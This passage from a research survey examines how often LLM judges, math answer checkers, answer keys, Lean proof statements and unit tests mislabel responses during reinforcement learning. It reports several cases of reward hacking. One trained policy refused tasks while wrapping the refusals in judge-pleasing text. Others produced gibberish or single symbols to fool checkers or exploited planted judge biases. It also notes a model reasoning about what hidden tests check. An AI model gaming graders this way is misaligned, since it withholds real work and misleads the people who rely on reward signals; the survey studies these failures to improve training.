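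To measure the combined effect of several known biases on their code judges, Venkatkrishna and colleagues modified the programs so that the wrong ones looked better and the correct ones looked worse. Accuracy fell from 88% to 84% for the 14-billion-parameter judge, from 75% to 65% for a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 50% to 41% for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Limiting the largest judge's reasoning to a quarter as much text during training also lowered its accuracy, from 73% to 58%.

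Judges also differ in leniency. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same responses from a small model. GPT-4o found 80% of the criteria met and GPT-5.1 found 55%. When the judges considered each criterion in a separate call and gave reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. The same two changes raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 63% to 82% on a sample of RubricEval. However, these changes multiply the cost of grading and may help mainly on disputed criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that separate calls changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points.

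### Why panels help less than expected

If judges erred independently, a majority vote of nine would be far more accurate than any one of them. In practice they tend to err on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. More judges would hardly help. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6.

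*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open models, whose combined votes gave as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Mixing different models helps somewhat. Judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Ignoring the correlation leads to false confidence. In the paper's repeated samples of 100 comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each comparison once found one in 52%.

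A majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge. Pan and colleagues checked four judges against human labels on difficult rubric verdicts. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right 69.5% of the time (kappa 0.39), while the best single judge was right 79.9% of the time (kappa 0.60). A split vote is therefore more useful for flagging a verdict for review than for deciding it.

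When a panel of judges grades responses in training, the errors they share matter more than their average error rate, because a response that exploits a shared error misleads most of the panel. None of the methods Gupta and Joshi survey for combining correlated judges had yet been tested in reinforcement learning.

### Judge accuracy and training results

Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using judges of different accuracy as graders. Judges that scored 81% or less on VerifyBench lowered the policy's performance, and judges that scored 92% or more raised it. The experiment used only four model judges, with none between 81% and 92%, so it doesn't show how accurate a judge must be to improve the policy.

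Yan and colleagues attribute the policy's decline under the 81%-accurate judge to bias in the rewards. If the judge's errors were random, correct answers would still earn more than wrong ones on average, and the policy should improve, only more slowly. The decline is consistent with a policy drifting towards the wrong answers its judge accepts. In the most extreme cases, some judges accept empty or contentless responses, and policies have collapsed into producing them.

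### Wrong verdicts and badly written rubrics

To follow a judge's errors through training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and another copy on science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge. They repeated both runs with gpt-oss-120b as a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics but played no part in training. On the untrained policy's medical responses, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority in 17% of verdicts. It gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of all verdicts and withheld deserved credit in 6.8%.

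Training made undeserved credits matter far more than one would expect from the 10.3%. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit, and counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% at the first check to 65% at the end. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. A policy that has already made the easy real improvements can still gain reward from the judge's mistakes.

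With the strong judge, 15% to 21% of new medical credits and 19% to 28% of new science credits were wrong, with no upward trend. In medical runs with the weak judge, the share of wrong credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each setting only once, but the difference between the two judges appeared in both fields.

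The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, for a point the response never stated, or for something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

A rubric can also reward the wrong things even if the judge applies it without error. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel models preferred its responses to the untrained policy's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

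The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% for being accurate or leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. Responses grew to 2.8 times their original length under the strong medical judge and 4.1 times under the weak one. A preference for length can therefore come from the rubric even if the judge has none. These quality ratings also come from models that were told to penalise padding, so physicians might have minded the extra length less.

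*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used criteria from physicians and found a similar pattern. After training, responses met a larger share of the rubric criteria but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured on physicians' criteria kept out of training. The paper attributes this to adding up criteria one by one. For example, if a rubric for chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten background facts, a response that includes all ten facts but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 67%, while one that only says to call an ambulance scores 33%. In one real case from the paper, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other text.

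Grouping the same criteria, so that a response earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group, recovered a third of the lost quality. Shortening the answers recovered almost none. Splitting a grade into separate questions limits how much a response can gain by fooling the judge on one question, but it also limits the penalty for failing the most important one.

### Biases that researchers planted

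Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced one bias at a time by adding 0.5 to a judge's ordinary score whenever a response had a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a particular layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the response itself. The bonus was large, since the researchers counted any ordinary score above 0.5 as success. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two datasets separately, one of medical questions and one of general instructions, for a total of eight runs.

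The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues defined the start as the point when the bonus had inflated the average score and the feature had become common among top-scoring responses. The two exceptions were blessings in the instruction data and the layout in the medical data. They suggest that the policy came across these features too rarely in those settings, and that longer training might have changed the result.

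How soon the policy began to exploit a bias seemed to depend on whether good responses already had the feature it favoured. The researchers compared the odds that successful and unsuccessful responses had the feature during the first 60 steps. In the three runs where exploitation began earliest, by step 116, the odds were about equal. In the two where it began latest, after step 450, the odds for successful responses were only about half those for unsuccessful ones. A feature that is common in good responses gets reinforced along with them, even before the bonus has much effect. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that a policy will first exploit biases towards features good answers often have, such as thoroughness or clear structure.

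Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the layout bias, probably because the layout was hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers directly asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

The damage to real performance depended on the planted bias. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1. Training with the bias towards certain words still raised it to 44.4, so the policy learned something useful while also exploiting the judge.

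### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before grading should be harder to fool. Liu and colleagues studied such judges using the same design as Gao and colleagues. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the proxies were smaller judges trained to imitate it. Some of the smaller judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. The table shows how well several of them agreed with the gold judge before policy training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement.

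| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, copied the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, learned to reason from rewards alone | 0.86 | Stayed low |
| 4B, copied the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
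| 4B, learned to reason from rewards alone | 0.85 | Stayed low |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training barely predicted how training would turn out. Every judge without reasoning produced a policy that it rated highly but the gold judge rated poorly, and larger judges only delayed this. Judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning seemed to do much better, producing policies that the gold judge also rated highly.

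But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the best-rated policy had stopped doing the tasks. It had learned to refuse the request and surround the refusal with text that led judges to approve of it. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected did this. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public test that uses GPT-4.1 to compare responses, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, although it was trained from a model with only 8 billion parameters. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't stop it.

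The policy took several hundred steps to find this strategy, and its scores began to rise quickly only after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. A shorter experiment would have shown steady, modest progress. The result also weakens any study that measures true quality with a stronger judge, including the one by Mahmoud and colleagues. They acknowledge that their panel may share blind spots with the judges it checks. If a policy's tricks work on both, they will look like real improvement.

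## How often do mathematical answer checkers and answer keys err?

Model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. In mathematics, developers often use answer checkers with hand-written rules instead. These checkers almost never accept an answer that differs from the key, but they reject roughly one correct answer in ten on common training problems. They also can't detect wrong answers in the key, and the keys to some widely used question sets contain many.

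### What a rule-based checker does

After extracting the final answer, the checker normalizes it by removing things that don't affect its meaning, such as spaces and typesetting commands. Simple checkers then test whether the result matches the key character for character. More elaborate ones parse both as mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal, for instance by checking that their difference is zero.

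A simple checker rejects 12/36 if the answer key lists 1/3. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) cites this example from earlier work by Cai and colleagues. A checker that compares the two as numbers would accept the answer.

The more elaborate checkers also fail in other cases. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a checker rejecting 45° as the size of an angle because the key gives π/4, the same angle in radians. In another example, the key gives the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and a checker rejects the policy's answer because it writes out the formula for that number. A developer could add a rule for each case, but there is no limit to the number of equivalent forms.

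### How many correct answers get rejected

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected responses from several models, and tested three popular checkers on them. They used GPT-4o to label which responses actually matched the answer key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93). The table gives recall, the share of correct answers that each checker accepted, for responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column covers a separate training set of general science questions.

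| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Verl's checker mainly compares strings, while the other two parse mathematical notation. On mathematics, all three had a precision of at least 99%, so at most about 1 in 100 of the answers they accepted failed to match the key. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower for the reasoning models than for weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the checkers handle badly. An error rate measured on a weak model can therefore understate the errors in training a strong one.

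Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model four times on each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math training set and collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models then re-examined these answers, and both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) as correct. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found only one that the models had wrongly marked correct.

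The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. The model produced about a million answers. If the checker accepted nearly all the others, it rejected about 10% of the correct ones. That is consistent with the table above and with the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi report for a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 test. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the key or the answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

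When Xu and colleagues trained policies on 5,000 of these problems, an average of 20% of responses were false negatives. They had picked problems on which few answers had passed, which favours problems the checker grades badly, so the rate in an ordinary run is probably lower. The errors mattered most early in training, when the checker found no correct response to half of the problems and the language models found none to only 35%. On the 15% of problems where only the language models found a correct response, the policy got an advantage of zero for every response, so it learned nothing from having solved them.

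### Full stops, line breaks and large numbers

Xin tested four checker configurations without using any model's responses, by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. Every rejection was therefore an error. The configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites they are supposed to handle. Without the 2,000 answers that Xin made up to cover rare forms, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

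The two lowest figures, 53.8% and 79.9%, are both from the program Math-Verify, run with different settings that produced different verdicts on half of the rewrites. With the better setting, which reads the typesetting language LaTeX, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation. Math-Verify accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. The configuration that scored 87.3% never rejected a rewrite, but it crashed or otherwise gave no verdict on the remaining 12.7%.

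These figures show which errors are possible, but they don't measure how often the errors occur in practice, because real responses don't contain such rewrites in the same proportions. Math-Verify accepted about 93% of correct answers in Huang and colleagues' mathematics data. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) found much smaller differences between checkers on real responses. It compared four rule-based checkers, from exact string matching to flexible numerical comparison, on 24,998 groups of eight responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Swapping one checker for another turned a positive advantage negative, or the reverse, in at most 0.83% of groups. The checkers mostly agreed because the model usually put a plain answer in the answer box.

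The audit also found a false positive. One configuration accepts a number $a$ for a key $b$ if

$$|a - b| \le 10^{-4}\,|b|$$

This rule allows for rounding, but it also accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The configuration accepted all 206 with keys of 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 with smaller keys. A policy could in principle earn rewards by estimating large counts instead of computing them exactly, but its estimates would need to be within 0.01% of the key. This makes the error much harder to exploit than that of a judge that accepts empty responses.

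### Errors within a group of responses

GRPO compares responses to the same problem, so it matters whether a checker's errors are spread evenly or concentrated on certain problems. In Xin's 24,998 groups, the correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, eight responses with this correlation are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Answers to the same problem often have the same form, so a checker that fails on one will probably fail on the others. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and 0.47 for fractions, but close to zero for answers with units.

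The 0.53 figure may overstate how much errors cluster. Xin calculated it from the checkers' verdicts rather than from human labels and did not control for problem difficulty, which can also make all eight responses pass or fail together.

False negatives do a different kind of harm when they cluster on the same problem. If all eight responses to a problem are correct and the checker rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38, so training discourages a correct answer. If the checker rejects all eight, the policy learns nothing from the problem.

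### What better checkers gained

Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that re-examines only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. Adding TinyV to training raised one policy's average score on four mathematics tests from 51.8% to 54.5% and another's from 57.2% to 60.0%. It also made training about 6% slower.

Most of the gain came from one of the four tests, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. The two policies gained 10.0 and 6.4 points there, but an average of only 0.2 and 1.6 points on the other three. The training problems were also ones on which the checker was known to reject correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based checker matters most when the training answers are hard to verify.

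Huang and colleagues built a similar two-stage checker, using an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model for the second stage. It raised a policy's average on six tests from 55.0% to 57.3%, at the cost of 25.7% more training time. They then fine-tuned the second-stage model to recognize correct answers more reliably. Before training, the two versions looked almost equally good on DeepScaleR:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong | Policy's best average score |
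|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 6.5% | 0.5% | 55.0% |
| Rules, then existing model | 3.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |
| Rules, then fine-tuned model | 2.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |

After about 450 training iterations, the policy learned to fool the fine-tuned checker by answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Its reward rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, collapsed. On general science questions, training with this checker lowered a policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, from 36.4% to 35.9%, while training with rules alone raised it to 41.4%.

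The existing model could also be fooled. In direct tests, it accepted bare symbols as correct answers 24% of the time, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to find the trick. A checker called xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first, did better. It accepted at most about 1% of the deceptive answers in the main categories they tested, and the policy did not learn to fool it. However, Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

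### Wrong keys in tests

All the error rates so far were calculated as if the answer key were correct. Most of the evidence on wrong keys comes from tests of finished models, which researchers have had more reason to re-examine than training sets. Errors in a test distort scores, but they don't affect what a model learns unless someone also trains it on the questions.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions per subject, producing a corrected sample called MMLU-Redux. After adjusting for subject size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are defective. The rate reached 57% in virology, where the most common fault was a wrong answer in the key. In other subjects, some questions had two right options or none, or referred to a missing equation.

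GSM8K, a school mathematics test, has very few wrong keys but more badly written questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, developed the method behind GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the test. They had several models answer 300 of the test questions and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. By their detailed count, they removed 26 questions as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed and corrected the key for only one, which makes 9% defective, though their text gives 5%. One removed question had ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. The method misses any defective question where all the models agree with the key, so the true number could be higher.

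Keys are much less reliable on very hard questions, which few people can check. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all of them with help from language models. They approved 668 as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle the status of the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they make up very roughly a quarter of the test. Some of the gain could also come from the review itself, because the reviewers used models' answers as evidence.

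A smaller review supports a high error rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible keys. It also describes a question about metal fatigue whose key is based on a limit of 10 million load cycles, although 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that uses 1 million is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

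### Wrong keys in training sets

We know less about the sets that developers train on. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, but these labels judge individual steps in mathematical solutions, so the figure is weak evidence about errors in final answers. They also describe a study by Zhu and Kang of training on answer keys that were meant to be wrong. The keys were answers that a checker had rejected, but 16.4% of them were correct, because the original keys were incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. In the same study, 62% of a sample of database-query tasks had annotation errors.

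None of these figures measures the share of wrong final answers in a typical mathematics training set. The results for the GSM8K test set and Humanity's Last Exam suggest that this share can be very low for simple problems and high for hard ones. The relabelling of GSM8K covered only the test set, not the 7,473 problems in the training set.

Wrong keys also don't always produce wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the policy's most common answer to each problem served as the key. At the start, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Most responses gave a wrong answer that differed from the wrong key, so the checker rightly rejected them. Wrong keys would cause far more wrong verdicts for a policy that usually solves the problems.

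### Formal proof

In formal mathematics, a program called a proof checker replaces the answer key. Lean is the most common proof checker in research on language models. The policy receives a theorem written in Lean's language and tries to write a proof of it. Lean's small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement expresses the problem originally written in words. Translation errors can be easy to miss. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing 2 by 0 also gives 0. A translator who forgets this can produce a theorem that means something different from the original problem.

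Some mistranslations make a problem too easy. One statement required a proof of an inequality but left out the other half of the task, finding when the two sides are equal. Another contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. An AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Accepting such a proof is a false positive when judged against the intended problem, even though the kernel checked the proof correctly.

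Other mistranslations make a problem impossible to solve. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 defective statements that two proving models had failed to prove. After they corrected the statements, one model proved three of them and the other proved two. Defects can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it, and the two effects can partly cancel out within one test.

Automated tools produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of five tests, with about 10,000 problems in total. Many of the versions overlap and a warning marks only a possible fault, so these figures don't give an error rate. The tools proved a defect in 398 cases. Half of these came from one test that declared statements as axioms, which lets a model "prove" a theorem by citing it.

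Proof-checking software can also have bugs. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let a command report success without a complete proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug.

Translation errors matter for training when a program writes the formal statements. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns a policy's answers into Lean statements, then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, a much higher share than for the rule-based checkers above. Still, policies trained with Lean proofs as a filter on their most common answers did about as well as policies trained with the correct answer keys. In one comparison, their averages over nine tests were 35.40 and 35.56.

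## How often do unit tests accept wrong code or reject correct code?

Each test in a suite supplies an input for the policy's program and specifies the expected result. In most training setups, the policy is rewarded only if its program passes every test. Most programs have far more possible inputs than any suite can try, so a wrong program can pass because no test exposes its bug. A suite can also reject a correct program if a test's expected result is wrong, or if the test uses an input that the task rules out or checks a detail that the task leaves open.

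Adding tests reduces how often a suite accepts wrong code, but not how often it rejects correct code. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a program that passes a larger suite also passes any part of it, so extra tests can only shrink the set of accepted programs. A correct program that fails an existing test will still be rejected, and a badly written new test will reject more correct programs.

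### Short programs

HumanEval, an early and widely used test of coding ability, has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764. They had ChatGPT write tricky inputs, altered these automatically to produce many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the 145 programs the original tests had accepted were wrong.

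One task is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep the order. The program passed all the original tests because the short lists in those tests happened to come out sorted. It failed when both lists contained 6, 8 and 1.

The choice of tests mattered more than the number. About 16 tests per task, picked partly because they had caught other models' mistakes, lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as far as the full set of 764 did.

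Liu, Xia and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. Their new tests took the expected outputs from the reference solutions, so the researchers had to rewrite them first. Otherwise, the new tests would have rejected programs that handled the date correctly.

Competition problems are harder, and developers often train on them. Competition sites publish the problems but usually not the tests, so the makers of training sets generate their own. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked the tests in one such set, CodeContests, against 1.72 million submissions already labelled correct or incorrect. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions.

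They found two main causes. The first was that only 67% of the generated tests had valid inputs. For example, a problem may ask for an order of tasks in which some must come before others. If a generated input requires A before B and B before A, no valid order exists and a correct program may crash. The second was that many problems have several right answers, but the dataset compared each output with only one. Under GRPO, a problem whose tests reject nearly every response mostly wastes computation, so these errors do less damage than would be expected from their number.

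In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) fixed these faults and measured the errors that remained. They removed invalid inputs from several datasets, wrote better checkers for problems with several right answers, and ran the tests on submissions to 2,000 problems. The last row of the table shows results for their own test suite, for which a language model studied wrong programs and wrote inputs to make them fail.

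| Test suite | Wrong accepted (one right answer) | Correct rejected (one right answer) | Wrong accepted (several right answers) | Correct rejected (several right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 24% | 1% | 22% | 15% |
| HardTests | 21% | 2% | 25% | 13% |
| TACO | 16% | 4% | 15% | 17% |
| CodeContests+ | 14% | 4% | 16% | 3% |
| CodeContests++ (new tests) | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

With valid inputs, CodeContests rejects only 1% of correct submissions to problems with one right answer, but every older suite accepts at least 14% of wrong ones. Shi and colleagues' own suite rejects 4% of submissions labeled correct, but they argue that some of these have bugs the competition's judges missed, so the 4% may partly reflect labeling errors.

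The high false positive rates had little effect on strong models' scores, because strong models write few wrong programs for the tests to accept. Stronger tests lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its accepted programs were wrong. The score of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its accepted programs were wrong. *OJBench* (2025), another set of competition problems, also found that every model's score fell as the number of tests grew.

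The test suite in *AetherCode* (2025) accepts every correct solution that its builders collected and rejects every incorrect one. It may still err in training, where a policy can write wrong programs unlike any in the collection.

### Tasks from real software projects

Most studies of larger programs use SWE-bench, whose tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request filed with the project. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, or change to the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model can't see. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

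The original developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not other people's solutions to the same issue. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three per task, to remove unsuitable ones, and released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of these 500 were still flawed.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

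The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where one would expect to find tests that reject correct work, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's range.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are over-specific. The issue is a request for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to read type hints, which are notes saying what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by that name, which the issue never mentions. If a model solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the import fails and the tests stop before checking whether the diagrams are right.

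In sympy-18199, the developers fixed three problems with one mathematical function in a single change. The task describes one of the three, but the tests cover all of them. OpenAI saw that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, with longer tasks from more varied projects. Its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. Researchers working with AI agents that could run the code judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

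Most of these faults make the grader reject good work, because the tests are too strict or the description omits or contradicts something they require. The agent-assisted review found that tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix were the main fault in only 4.1% of the 731 tasks, and the engineers' review found 9.4%. The filter may have missed some weak tests, because part of its evidence came from records of failed attempts, and a weak test shows up when an incomplete fix passes.

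A model can pass some tasks that reviewers considered broken. The highest pass rate had reached 80.3%, so that model failed 19.7% of tasks. Even if all of those failures were on broken tasks, the model still passed other tasks that reviewers considered broken, making up 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain many of these passes, but probably not all of them.

### Guessing what the hidden tests check

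A model can pass an over-strict test by knowing or guessing what the test checks. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It decided to add the parameter and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including this one.

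OpenAI presents the case as evidence of contamination, because the model had evidently learned about Django's release notes in training. The case also shows a model using a belief about the grader while deciding what to write, but it doesn't show that passing the tests was the model's goal. A programmer who knew how the project later solved the problem might choose the same parameter because it worked well. The remark about hidden tests comes from a single attempt, and SWE-bench tasks describe real issues whose tests could be in any model's training data.

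If such a task were used in training, though, a model that did only what the issue specifies would get no reward for a working fix, while a model that also tried to predict what the tests were likely to require would sometimes get one. The false negative is systematic, and the policy can avoid it by getting better at predicting the grader. When a checker rejects "1/2" because the key has "0.5", the policy only needs to learn a harmless habit of notation. No fixed habit will supply the name of a hidden function, because the name changes from task to task.

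Part of this skill is good programming practice. Programmers often infer unstated requirements from the names and conventions in the surrounding code, and a user would want a model to do the same. OpenAI tried to allow for this in its second audit by letting the agents study the rest of the project before deciding that a description was incomplete. The problem is requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, which a model can meet only by knowing the tests or making a lucky guess.

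### Wrong patches that pass

Several studies have looked for mistakes in patches that SWE-bench accepted. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 accepted patches from three coding systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

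They then had a language model write tests to find differences in behaviour between the accepted patches and the developers' own. Of the accepted patches, 260 (29.6%) behaved differently. A difference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51, often because the issue didn't say what should happen. From this they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, a figure that counts none of the undecided cases.

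One of the wrong patches was for sympy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, creating a point with real coordinates failed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. Points with real coordinates then worked and the tests passed, but the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and found that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had insufficient tests. On these 26 tasks, 92 of 584 accepted patches (16%) were wrong. In an example from the wider SWE-bench collection, a curve-fitting function was supposed to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the test only covered data missing from both. SWE-bench had also recorded 79 wrong patches as passing because of bugs in the program that reads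 the test results, which couldn't handle results spread over several lines, for example. These 79 patches overlap slightly with the 92.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, found many more. The researchers first wrote tests for the lines of code that each fix affects. They then had a model write subtly wrong versions of the developers' patch that still passed the tests, and added tests to catch those. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading systems. At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

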